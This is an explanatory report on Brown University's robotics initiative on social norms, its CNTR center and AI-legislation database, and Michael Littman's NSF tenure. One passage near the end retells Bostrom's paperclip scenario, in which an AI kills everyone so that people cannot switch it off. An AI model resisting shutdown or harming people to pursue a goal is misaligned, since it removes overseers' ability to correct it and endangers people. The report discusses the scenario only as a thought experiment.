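# From the Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative to Later Responsible AI Work at Brown University

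## The robotics initiative and its research on social norms, from about 2013

The Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative (HCRI) is a group of faculty, students and affiliates at Brown University who study how robots can meet human needs and fit into human society. It began around 2013 with the computer scientist Michael Littman and the psychologist Bertram Malle as co-leaders. Much of its research concerns social norms and how a robot could learn and obey them. Social norms are the rules of conduct that members of a community follow and expect one another to follow.

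Brown has since added other groups that work on how artificial intelligence affects people. The Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR), led by the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, is part of the university's Data Science Institute (DSI). The AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), led by Ellie Pavlick, started in 2025 and has $20 million in funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Littman left to run NSF's AI division and later returned to Brown. HCRI predates all of this, but that alone does not show that the later work came from it.

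### Founding and funding

The Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative (HCRI) was an informal collaboration from about 2013 and became an organization with a budget at the end of 2015. Brown University's *Robotics initiative gets University support* describes the group as about three years old when Brown began to fund it in January 2016. The name was in use by May 2014, when Brown University (2014) introduced Malle as a co-leader of HCRI in an interview about moral robots. In The Brown Daily Herald's *HCRI advances technology to solve human problems*, Malle dated the official launch to December 2015; the provost, Richard Locke, had agreed to support the group that summer.

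Robots had spent decades in factories, away from the public, and were now moving into homes and hospitals and onto roads. Littman argued that making robots useful in those places required psychology and other fields, because computer scientists and engineers do not know enough on their own about what people need and how they behave. Malle specialized in how people judge one another's intentions and assign blame, and he had begun to ask whether a machine could do something similar.

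University funding paid for an associate director (Peter Haas, a former drone entrepreneur), a postdoctoral researcher, conferences, and seed grants. HCRI also got rooms on the eighth floor of the Sciences Library, including a laboratory furnished as a living room, where researchers could watch people deal with robots in a homelike setting. The group sorted its work into six clusters. Robots for Scientific Research covered machines for fields such as geology and archaeology, and Motion Systems Science covered movement in the real world. Design and Making covered robots built for particular tasks, Perception and Decision-Making covered computer vision and AI, and Robots for Independent Living covered health care and old age. The sixth, Ethics, Policy, and Security, looked for ways to ease robots safely into society.

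It is unclear how broad HCRI's mix of fields was. Its undated staff page lists 28 researchers: seven from computer science, seven from Malle's own department of cognitive, linguistic and psychological sciences, six from engineering, and most of the rest from the natural sciences and applied mathematics. There is one economist and nobody from philosophy, sociology or law. Scholars from those fields took part mainly through events. Economists, philosophers and legal scholars joined roboticists at HCRI's first symposium on the social effects of robotics, in 2015, and Brown University later published reflections by the two organizers, Littman and Malle. Littman worried that robots would widen inequality by letting owners of capital do without workers. Malle focused on honesty. He argued that people read emotions into machines that have none, so a robot deceives them if it acts warmly and disappoints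 them if it acts coldly. He also thought that a robot with one narrow job, such as caring for one person in one apartment, would be far easier to fit to local norms than a universal robot, which he considered unrealistic.

### What a norm is, and what a robot would need

Malle developed the theory largely with Matthias Scheutz, who runs a human-robot interaction laboratory at Tufts University. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divides moral competence into four components: a system of norms and the language to talk about them, moral cognition and affect (noticing and evaluating violations), moral decision making and action, and moral communication, such as explaining or justifying one's actions. A robot that always behaved well but could neither recognize a violation nor explain a choice would therefore lack most of these components.

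The first component got the most attention. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that human norms are learned flexibly, structured in the mind, triggered by context and continuously updated. (Joseph Austerweil was then a cognitive scientist at Brown.) Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, defined a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that one another follow it.

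Both conditions matter. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so this is a common preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm. Demand also comes in degrees, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and a robot needs those degrees in order to know which norm should give way when it cannot satisfy two at once. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, put all of this into one expression:

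$$N := \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

Here *S* is the community, *C* is the context, and *A* is the action. *D* marks the action as prescribed or prohibited, with a force *f* from −1 (strictly forbidden) through 0 (permitted) to +1 (strictly required). *P* is prevalence, the extent to which people comply.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz thought that a robot could not learn social norms by watching people alone. People who obey a prohibition usually do nothing that an observer could see. Behavior alone also does not distinguish norms from desires. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is guided by a norm. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a program infers people's goals from their behavior, because the program may confuse what everyone likes with what everyone is obliged to do. They recommended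 a hybrid approach in which researchers would first identify the norms that apply to the robot's job and build them in, and the robot would then revise them through instruction, observation, and other people's approval or disapproval.

### A robot with two norms it cannot both obey

Malle, Bello and Scheutz pointed to an algorithm that Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts developed to resolve conflicts between norms. It offers the clearest numerical example, although it is not HCRI work. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) gave each norm a weight and let a simulated robot suspend a norm at any time step, for a penalty equal to that weight. The penalty is multiplied by 0.99 for each step into the future.

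In one example from this research, a robot vacuums floors. One norm requires it to keep every room clean (weight 1), and another requires it to avoid damage to itself (weight 200). The robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Leaving the floor uncleaned for those three steps carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, while vacuuming the puddle at once breaks the safety norm and carries a penalty of 200. The robot therefore waits, and if a person makes a mess in the other room meanwhile, it cleans that.

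A harder case in the same simulation shows how much the robot's choice depends on the settings. Kasenberg and Scheutz added a norm against letting people come to harm (weight 40,000) and one against interrupting someone who is speaking (weight 5). There is broken glass on the floor, and a person is on the phone in the next room. Ignoring the glass carries a penalty of at least 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot, for a penalty of 200. Interrupting the call to warn the person and then leaving the glass there carries a penalty of 103.96, so the robot interrupts. The interruption accounts for 3.96 of that. The other 100 is for leaving the floor dirty forever, and it is that low only because violations far in the future count for so little. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for the dirty floor alone would be 200, and the robot would vacuum the glass. Kasenberg and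 Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They also chose the weights by hand, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms.

### The DARPA project and its experiments

Malle, Littman and Austerweil set out to use data to replace hand-chosen weights, which are guesses about what a community cares about. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, funded the project. DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) announced that a team from Brown and Tufts, led by Malle, had completed the project. The agency credited the team with a model of human norms that programmers can code into machines, and with an algorithm that learns norms from human responses.

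*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes two of the experiments. In the first, 100 people each saw four photographs of everyday scenes, such as a library or a jogging path, and had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. For the library, 84% of those asked about permissions wrote "reading" and 68% "studying". The answers depended heavily on the scene. Of the 56 leading permitted actions across eight scenes, only five appeared in more than one.

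In the second experiment, 360 people judged actions from a list instead of producing their own. Half the actions on each list came from the top answers for that scene and half from the top answers for other scenes. Participants judged 97.2% of the actions from the same scene to be permitted, and 66.1% of those from other scenes. Two thirds is a high acceptance rate for actions that came from other scenes. That rate ranged from 43% in the library to 75% on the jogging path.

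The learning algorithm treated each participant as a source of evidence for or against a norm. It gave each norm an interval between 0 and 1. A higher interval meant the norm was more likely to hold, and a wider one meant there was less evidence. A rule against yelling in a library might get [0.9, 1], and a rule against talking there might get [0.3, 0.6].

Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, found that prescriptions were more specific to particular scenes than prohibitions were. In answers from 119 people, 87.5% of the leading prescriptions belonged to a single scene, compared with 48.8% of the leading prohibitions. People also listed fewer prohibitions (4.95 on average, compared with 6.37 prescriptions) and agreed on them less. A replication with 120 people per type of norm found the same differences. Malle and colleagues suggest that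 a place reminds people what they should do there, whereas they think of a prohibition only once somebody considers the forbidden act. A robot designed this way would load the prescriptions for a room when it enters.

These figures come from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They reported rules for scenes shown in photographs, and nobody observed their behavior. The researchers also chose public places because shared norms were most likely there, so some of the agreement comes from the choice of scenes. People may agree less about the norms in a private home, where a care robot would work.

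Malle, Rosen and colleagues used these methods in a plan for an actual robot. Researchers would collect a starting set of norms for a role such as nurse's assistant. The robot would then propose actions in a text game or in virtual reality, and people from the hospital would correct it. It might start with "be quiet in a patient's room" and learn that it should still announce itself when it brings medication. Efficiency would be another norm, perhaps with a force of 0.3, so that the robot could weigh speed against politeness on a single scale. As of 2020, the model had not been fully tested. The norms research had produced a definition, data on people, and algorithms, but no robot that had shown norm competence among the public. HCRI reported that the organizers of the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition, placed its norms project among the ten strongest of the 59 teams still in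 the contest.

### ARIES, the robotic pet

HCRI's other large project, Affordable Robotic Intelligence for Elderly Support (ARIES), was a partnership with the toy company Hasbro, which already sold animatronic cats and dogs as companions for older people. (ARIES is separate from ARIA, the institute for AI assistants that Brown won in 2025, though NSF funded both.) Brown University's *Brown / Hasbro team to design smart robotic companions to assist seniors* (2017) described a plan to make the pets intelligent enough to help find lost keys or glasses and to remind their owners about medication, perhaps with a nudge or a purr. Malle led the project and Littman was co-principal investigator, with colleagues from Brown's medical school, two local hospitals and the University of Cincinnati. Price was a design constraint, as Hasbro's pets cost about $100, while comparable robots cost $5,000 to $6,000.

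The grant was $999,803. The National Science Foundation's award record lists its dates as August 2017 to August 2023, twice the three years first announced. The team promised a study of what older people struggle with, a small animal-like robot, and tests of the robot's safety and usefulness with healthy adults and with people who have cognitive impairments.

The published results are more modest. In January 2026 the National Science Foundation's public archive had three papers under the award. One is the 2019 paper on norm competence. Another, *Co-designing Technologies for Well Being* (2021), concerns a design class at Cincinnati in which students worked with older adults and caregivers on ideas for the next generation of pets. The third is an experiment on trust in robots with 798 participants in 32 conditions, or about 25 in each. The experiment varied whether a robot became more or less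 reliable, capable, ethical or sincere. Two dimensions described people's trust better than four. These were whether the robot can do the job and whether it is honest and decent. None of the three papers reports a trial of a finished ARIES pet with its intended users.

### Partnerships, and HCRI since 2020

HCRI also joined the Partnership on AI, in which companies, universities and civil society groups develop good practices for AI. It was one of 18 new members, a group that included the MIT Media Lab, PayPal and the Wikimedia Foundation. An older version of the partnership's website has an entry titled *Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative, Brown University*, but HCRI may no longer be a member. In 2021 Littman co-founded another group at Brown, BIG-AI.

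HCRI left few traces after 2020 and seems to have gone quiet without formally ending. The ARIES grant ran until 2023, and Malle continued to publish on norms, though his 2021 paper carries his department's name and not the initiative's. In July 2026 HCRI's home page was still up, with items on a drone curriculum by the roboticist Stefanie Tellex and a start-up that had begun in the group's workshop, but it showed no dated recent activity and no notice of closure. Brown still described Littman as co-director in June 2025.

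| Body or post | Start | Host | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRI | About 2013; official launch December 2015 | Brown University | Michael Littman and Bertram Malle |
| CNTR | Early 2020s | Data Science Institute (DSI), Brown | Suresh Venkatasubramanian |
| ARIA | 2025 | Brown University | Ellie Pavlick |
| Associate provost for AI | 2025 | Brown University | Michael Littman |

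## The Center for Technological Responsibility and its work on AI law, 2021 to 2026

HCRI was already becoming less visible when Suresh Venkatasubramanian joined Brown in 2021. He had a doctorate from Stanford, according to New India Abroad's *Brown's Venkatasubramanian builds portal tracking U.S. AI laws*, and he worked on algorithmic fairness, the study of how to find and correct bias in machine learning. HCRI's researchers wanted a robot to learn and obey a community's rules. Venkatasubramanian focused on software that already helps decide who gets a mortgage or a job, or who stays in jail before trial, and on rules for the people who build and use it.

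### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Venkatasubramanian advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for 15 months, until August 2022. While there, he helped produce the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House released on October 4, 2022. It sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. These systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should know when a system is being used, get an explanation of its results, and be able to turn to a human instead where appropriate.

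The team deliberately left technical terms undefined and focused on the technology's effect on people. Venkatasubramanian said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* that what one person calls linear regression, another calls machine learning and a third calls AI. In Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), he said that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in detention before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same.

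The Blueprint was nonbinding guidance, so a person whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a loan gained no right to sue, and companies were free to ignore it. When it came out, Venkatasubramanian thought it gave others something to act on, and he named regulation, industry practice, and guidance on what governments will or won't build as the "levers" for advancing it. That is a reasonable account of how guidance works, but it means the Blueprint's effect depends on later decisions by governments and companies. He also compared automated systems with prescription drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration keeps off the market until they have been rigorously tested, but the Blueprint gave no agency a similar power over automated systems.

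The document is now in the online archive of the Biden White House. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI, and much of the lawmaking has moved to the states. State bills became the subject of Venkatasubramanian's main project at Brown.

### A center inside the Data Science Institute

Venkatasubramanian, who was deputy director of Brown's Data Science Initiative in 2022, came back from Washington with a plan for a new center within it. The initiative's director, the biologist Sohini Ramachandran, also planned to bring in Brown's existing center for computational molecular biology. The two additions would turn the initiative into an institute, equal in status to Brown's institutes for brain science and the humanities. The initiative is now the Data Science Institute, and the center he planned is CNTR.

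CNTR dates its founding to April 2024 and celebrated its first anniversary the following spring. But an article from the computer science department's annual magazine, *Conduit*, which CNTR reprinted in December 2024, dates Brown's announcement of the center to 2023. Probably the center began formal operation in April 2024, after that announcement. The team had already started its project on AI legislation in 2023.

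CNTR's stated mission is to reorient computer science education, research and technology toward everyone's needs, "especially those that technology has left behind". At its first anniversary it had nine affiliated faculty and five doctoral students. In November 2026 CNTR's *People* page listed about twice as many doctoral students, along with dozens of undergraduates. Its nine core collaborators include a historian, an anthropologist, a scholar of Africana studies and a philosopher, whereas HCRI was much more a group of scientists and engineers.

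There is no sign that HCRI contributed to the center. CNTR's account of its founding traces the idea to faculty and students interested in fairness in computing and does not mention HCRI. Neither Littman nor Malle appears on the center's list of people. Ellie Pavlick, who leads ARIA, is listed as a "community contributor", and Venkatasubramanian is a co-director of ARIA. HCRI's cluster on ethics, policy and security had a similar concern with easing technology safely into society, but this similarity does not show that HCRI influenced the center.

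Teaching takes up a good part of CNTR's effort. At its two-week AI Policy Summer School, graduate students in computing and related fields learn the basics of AI policy, then go to Washington to discuss it with congressional offices. The school had 267 applicants for 14 places in 2025, its first year. CNTR also helps produce a handbook for instructors who want to teach the social side of computing. Michelle Ding, an undergraduate, had the idea, and more than 20 students worked on it. The center's research covers the governance of genetic data and the sociotechnical evaluation of large language models, which includes the people and institutions around a model. Researchers affiliated with CNTR have also studied such models in the role of therapist.

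### AISLE and how it reads a bill

CNTR's largest public project is AISLE, which collects American bills on AI and records what each one covers. Its website opened on March 2, 2026. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in three years. Some were substantial, but others, in the team's experience, contained little beyond the word "AI" in the title.

AISLE starts with LegiScan, a database of state and federal legislation, and copies the AI-related bills into a searchable public library. At launch the library held more than 5,000. The project's policy team then chooses bills for close reading and assigns them to trained students, who each work through the same questionnaire. Brown University gives its length as 159 questions in six categories: labor, education, synthetic content, data protection, bias and discrimination, and accountability and transparency. (CNTR counted 158 questions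 in seven categories at the launch. The seventh appears to be institutions, such as new agencies that a bill would create.) Nearly all the questions have yes-or-no answers. The website turns the answers into a "bill profile", with a chart and a percentage for each category:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered yes}}{\text{questions in the category}} \times 100\%$$

Most of the readers are undergraduates. CNTR's *Legislation Lab* accepts undergraduates from any university, with no AI policy experience required, and also recruits law students, policy fellows and graduate researchers as advanced scorers. About 100 bills had profiles at launch. CNTR (2026) reported that 25 students had scored 136 bills by the end of the first 12-week round. A bill counted as scored only after at least one graduate student and two undergraduates had read it. CNTR required multiple readers because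 the first version of AISLE had few scorers, and the team had warned that individual bias or inconsistency could affect the results.

### One bill profile, and what a percentage measures

CNTR chose Hawaii's House Bill 1782 as its example at the launch. The bill, Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to artificial intelligence for the protection of minors* (2026), opens with the finding that generative AI is increasingly accessible to children. It would set safeguards and penalties for conversations between minors and AI companions or other chatbots. The bill's profile shows many provisions on data protection and some on accountability. CNTR drew attention to the answer that the bill creates a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company themselves instead of waiting for the state to do so.

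The scoring gives the right to sue no extra weight, although that right may matter more than anything else in such a bill. The question list for the first version, which CNTR (2025) published in full, had 28 questions on data protection, so a yes on the right to sue added about 3.6 percentage points. A yes on whether the bill "references" data minimization, the principle of collecting no more data than necessary, added the same amount. A bill that mentioned the principle in passing would score the same on that question as one that enforced it strictly.

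People can also disagree about the same bill. Hawaii's superintendent of education, Hayashi (2026), testified in favor of HB 1782, while the technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked senators to reject it. Both sides could use the profile, because it records what is in the bill, not whether those provisions would work or be worth their cost. The version Hayashi supported was to take effect on July 1, 3000. Hawaii's legislators use such dates as placeholders while they negotiate, but AISLE's first questionnaire had no question about effective dates, so a bill could have scored well even if it would not take effect for centuries. Both chambers had passed HB 1782 by mid-April 2026, and on April 23 the Senate received notice of the House members who would negotiate the final text, according to FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence for the protection of minors* (2026).

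Venkatasubramanian accepts this limit and presents it as the purpose of the design. "This is not advocacy," he told The Brown Daily Herald for *Brown researchers launch database breaking down world of AI legislation* (2026). The team decided against grades because readers might take them as support for one proposal over another. But CNTR has also described more ambitious aims, including assessing the "maturity" of legislation and, on its recruitment page, evaluating how effective AI policies are. A count of provisions cannot show how effective a policy is. The questionnaire is also not entirely neutral, since somebody has to decide which provisions are worth asking about. Tomo Lazovich, who directs AISLE's policy work, told the Herald that the team wants to think about what should be in bills and then check whether it is there.

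### The first version's findings

The first version, from March 2025, had five categories: accountability and transparency, data protection, bias and discrimination, labor force, and institutions. Education and synthetic content were added later. The team applied it to 23 bills, seven federal and 16 from the states, and reported the results in CNTR's *Understanding AI Legislation*.

Nearly all the bills (95%) defined AI or automated decision systems, and most of the definitions closely followed established ones. Only 30% defined anything specific to generative AI. No bill reached 50% in every category. Ten of the 23 reached that level in each of accountability, bias, and institutions, but only one did in data protection, and labor got little attention in any of the bills.

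Part of that pattern comes from the questionnaire. The institutions category had four questions, so a bill needed two yes answers to reach 50%, while the data protection category required 14. Many states also handle privacy in separate bills, as CNTR points out, and the sample did not include those. The comparison between state and federal bills is also weak because the sample was small. CNTR found high coverage in at least half the categories for 68.8% of state bills (11 of 16) and 14.2% of federal bills (one of seven). Several of the federal bills were narrow by design, such as one on the future of jobs. CNTR acknowledges that its selection, which left out bills on facial recognition and surveillance, did not represent AI legislation as a whole.

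### 1,804 bills by computer

A study with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization, used a much larger sample in place of close reading. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,804 bills introduced by state legislators and members of Congress between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "facial recognition" and "deep fake", and used rules to exclude bills that mentioned a term only in passing. They could not search for "AI" alone because "ai" is a word in Hawaiian and "AI/AN" stands for American Indian and Alaska Native.

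They then used topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The method produced 12 groups and estimated how strongly each bill was associated with each group. One group began "patient, nursing, health, hospital", and another began "sexual, child, image, offense". The researchers combined the 12 groups by hand into seven subjects, and a bill could belong to more than one subject.

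| Subject | Bills | Share from states |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 | 92% |
| AI task forces | 531 | 77% |
| Education | 335 | 83% |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 319 | 90% |
| Health | 189 | 90% |
| Law enforcement | 144 | 92% |
| Social media safety | 106 | 91% |

New York alone introduced more bills on synthetic content than Congress did. The large totals that people quote for AI legislation can mislead, because about 30% of the bills (second row) would mainly set up a group to study the subject. All the figures are for bills introduced, so they do not show how many became law.

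A keyword search finds bills that use certain words, not all of which are about AI. The health group includes a Virginia bill that would require hospital emergency departments to keep a physician on duty, and the education group includes a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural issues contest. Pham and colleagues also left out more than 20 Puerto Rican bills because they were in Spanish and the tools handled only English. The search would also miss a bill about Venkatasubramanian's spreadsheet, the one whose score keeps people in jail, if the bill used none of the listed terms. The Blueprint avoided technical labels for much the same reason, but a computer search needs some.

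### Borrowed text and circular definitions

Legislators often copy from model bills, which are templates that companies or advocacy groups write for them. Pham and colleagues compared bills with three templates, which came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), and, reportedly, the human resources company Workday. They split every text into sentences, ignored those under ten words, and scored how closely each remaining sentence of the template matched the bill. They counted a bill as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more.

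In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) found twelve bills that matched the Lawyers' Committee template. One was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that follows the template almost sentence by sentence but drops its section on data security. Four bills matched the ALEC template. Matches with the Workday text peaked in 2024 and then fell, possibly because journalists had exposed it that March, although the data for 2025 cover less than four months. The method mostly reproduced what the journalists had found by reading, but it missed a Connecticut bill on their list and found an additional one from Oklahoma.

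Shared text does not show who copied whom. Some bills from 2023 already resembled the Workday template, and Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether legislators had seen it privately or its drafters had borrowed from the bills. A high score can also hide an important change. If a legislator replaces "shall" with "may" in a long sentence, the sentence still matches but no longer imposes a duty.

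The last part of the study examines definitions within a single bill. The researchers drew each defined term as a point, with an arrow from one term to another wherever the first definition uses the second. If the arrows lead back to where they started, the definitions are circular. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports and background checks, has a loop of this kind. It defines a "consumer report" as, in part, information from a "consumer reporting agency", and a consumer reporting agency as, in part, a business that assembles information to furnish consumer reports. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, have used this loop to argue that they are not agencies, so what they sell is not a report and some of the law's requirements do not apply to them.

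A yes-or-no questionnaire would miss this problem because both terms have definitions. The graph shows it immediately, but it also shows loops that hardly matter, so a lawyer still has to decide which ones a company could exploit. In the AI Civil Rights Act, which the ACLU had endorsed, the definition of "process" refers to "personal data", which refers to "de-identified data", which refers back to "process". Pham and colleagues would break that loop by deleting the words "with respect to personal data" from the definition of "process" and naming the kind of data wherever the bill uses the term.

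## Michael Littman at the National Science Foundation and back at Brown, 2022 to 2026

Michael Littman, HCRI's co-director, became head of NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS) in July 2022, during Venkatasubramanian's last weeks at the White House. IIS funds much of the agency's AI research. In July 2025 Littman returned to Brown as its first associate provost for AI. Four weeks later Brown announced the ARIA institute, whose NSF grant came through IIS.

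### A professor on loan

NSF borrows many of its senior scientists from universities. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows these loans for up to four years, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015). The scientist remains a university employee, and NSF reimburses the university for most of the salary, according to EPTA's *National Science Foundation*. Littman's appointment appears to have been of this kind, since Brown's computer science department announced in May 2022 that he would keep his role at Brown while he served.

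That announcement was for a two-year term, but he stayed for three years. *Man + Machine*, a profile in Brown Alumni Magazine (Baek, 2025), described a three-year term and a contract that would end in July 2025. NSF confirmed his departure in a newsletter that summer. None of these sources explains the third year, but NSF probably extended the loan, which the four-year limit allowed.

Non-federal employees on loan to NSF held 18 of its 36 division directorships in October 2024, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). The inspectors objected because federal guidance lets such people lead projects and assign work, but not rate, discipline or reward staff, and NSF had let them do all of these. NSF agreed with the finding, so future directors of IIS may have to be federal employees.

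### What IIS funds and what its director decides

IIS funds research on machine learning, robotics, computer vision, human language, data science, the ways people use computers, and the social effects of computing. Its budget was $217.69 million in fiscal year 2023, about a fifth of the total for NSF's computing directorate, according to NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*. NSF requested almost the same amount for IIS for 2025, but Congress held the whole agency at its 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

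Baek called Littman the foundation's "AI czar", which overstates his control. The computing directorate planned to spend $344 million on AI in 2023, more than IIS's entire budget, so much of the money went through other units.

The division director also enters late in the review of a proposal. A program officer chooses the reviewers, usually three to ten experts from outside NSF, and then recommends that the director fund or decline the project. If the director approves an award, grants officers check the finances and issue it. The director can reject a recommendation, but by then the reviewers and the program officer have done most of the selection.

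### The work Littman gets credit for

In Brown University's *Michael Littman Appointed as Brown’s Inaugural Associate Provost for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), provost Francis Doyle listed Littman's achievements at NSF. Doyle said Littman was a lead author of two government reports, the 2023 update to the national plan for AI research and an agenda for international collaboration. He also credited Littman with leading an education initiative, EducateAI, and helping to establish an institute that uses AI to identify and support children with speech and learning delays.

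A letter announcing an appointment is bound to be generous, and "spearheaded" may credit Littman with much work that other people did. The national plan is the best documented item. Littman told Baek that colleagues informed him on his first day that he was co-chair of the government's working group on AI research and had to write the plan. He wrote it with co-chairs from the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. IIS's ordinary grants and the National AI Research Institutes program, which was running before he arrived, would have continued under any director.

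In Littman's last months at NSF, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on his first day in office in January 2025. Littman said most of what his colleagues had spent two years trying to carry out was revoked with it. By February he was describing the job as "nonstop whack-a-mole". A federal hiring freeze stopped NSF from interviewing candidates to succeed him, and his deputy, Wendy Nilsen, became acting director. Littman still hoped to finish a roadmap of NSF's AI work and some lessons on AI for its staff.

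### How NSF chooses an AI institute

The National AI Research Institutes are large, multi-university centers, each funded with $16 million to $20 million over four or five years. ARIA came out of NSF's August 2023 call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*. Under "Strengthening AI", one of the call's three themes, NSF sought progress on three goals together. Grounding meant a system should understand the concepts it works with. Instructability meant it should change its behavior appropriately when an ordinary user corrects it. Alignment meant its operations should fit the facts, people's intentions and society's expectations. Teams that mainly proposed larger models and more data had to show why they expected a breakthrough.

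Applicants first sent a short proposal, and NSF gave them nonbinding advice on whether to submit a full one. A panel then reviewed the full proposals, and NSF could question a team's leaders by video before it decided. Companies could help pay for an institute in return for a royalty-free license to its inventions. They had no part in the review, but NSF could show them the finalists' proposals and consider their comments.

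NSF's planned schedule for this theme fell entirely within Littman's term:

| Step | Planned date | Littman's position |
|---|---|---|
| Short proposals due | January 2024 | Director of IIS |
| Full proposals due | May 2024 | Director of IIS |
| Video interviews | November 28 to December 20, 2024 | Director of IIS; Brown announces his new post on December 4 |
| Decisions | About April 2025 | Director of IIS; also planning for his Brown post |
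| Institutes start | June 2025 | In his last weeks at NSF |

NSF ran late, since ARIA's grant did not begin until October 2025.

### The award to Brown and the rules on conflicts of interest

Brown University (2025) announced the ARIA institute on July 29. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal grant records, lists IIS as the awarding office and Information Technology Research, a separate unit in the same directorate, as the funding office. The division that Littman had led until that summer had therefore made a large award to his employer.

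People on loan to NSF have a conflict of interest when a proposal from their home university reaches their division, and they must not handle it, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017). An official responsible for conflicts then decides who will take over and keeps a written record. *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the National Science Foundation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) also covers personal ties, such as having written a paper with an applicant in the previous 48 months. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), NSF also refuses new proposals on which a current staff member would be a senior investigator.

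These rules depend heavily on individuals' honesty. When the inspector general's auditors tested NSF's system for handling proposals, it displayed a warning about conflicts of interest but let staff click past it. One division director was able to open the confidential reviews of a proposal she had written. She and two colleagues in the test were visibly uncomfortable and said they would not normally do this. NSF thought the risk was too low to justify changing the system. That was eight years before the ARIA award, and NSF may have changed the system since.

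No known public record shows whether Littman recused himself from ARIA. NSF's farewell notice and Brown's letter about his new job do not mention a recusal, but such announcements rarely would, so the omission is not evidence that he took part in the decision. A recusal would also have left an awkward arrangement. Erion Plaku, who co-led the institutes program, worked in Littman's division, so someone else would have had to act on a recommendation from Littman's own staff.

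For a year after leaving NSF, former staff may not represent anyone in dealings with the agency over a proposal or project. This rule was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *One-year NSF post-employment restrictions*. Littman's new job at Brown included leading efforts to win outside funding, but someone else had to handle those efforts with NSF until the summer of 2026.

### Paper clips and Littman's views on AI risk

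Soon after Littman arrived at NSF, a colleague complained that he had not decorated his office. Littman asked DALL-E, an AI image generator, to make a globe out of paper clips, a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story about an AI system whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. In the story, the system kills everyone, because people could switch it off and because the iron in their blood is useful, and then turns the Earth into paper clips. DALL-E produced a picture of the Earth made of interlocking paper clips, and Littman printed it.

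Baek presents this as a small experiment on whether AI might destroy humanity, though Littman, a former president of his college mime troupe, probably meant it as a joke. A harmless result was almost certain, because DALL-E makes a picture and stops, and Littman had asked for one picture, not for as many paper clips as possible. Bostrom's argument is about a system that plans and acts to achieve a goal, so the picture is no evidence against it.

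Littman thinks the dangers of AI are real but often exaggerated. In 2021 he chaired the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which periodically assesses the state of the field. Before he left for NSF, he said that researchers whose ideas were reaching the public had a responsibility to prevent harm, and that NSF could help by funding people who study the problem. In Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025), he said he usually tells people who ask whether they should worry that "it's not as bad as you think." He added that some of it is bad, and pointed to slower hiring for entry-level jobs. He did not give an argument against the extreme scenarios.

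In an October 2026 interview about the limits of current methods, Littman said that AI systems need exhausting amounts of data and do not make the creative leaps that animals do (Scallan, 2026, *From teaching machines to teaching people*). Although he was a founder of HCRI, he thought a robot that could find its way around someone's house was still very far off. In mathematics, however, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a system can learn from its own attempts, and Littman said this had been quite effective. Computers can also check results in much of software and computer security, which weakens any general reassurance drawn from the limits he described.

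### Associate provost for AI

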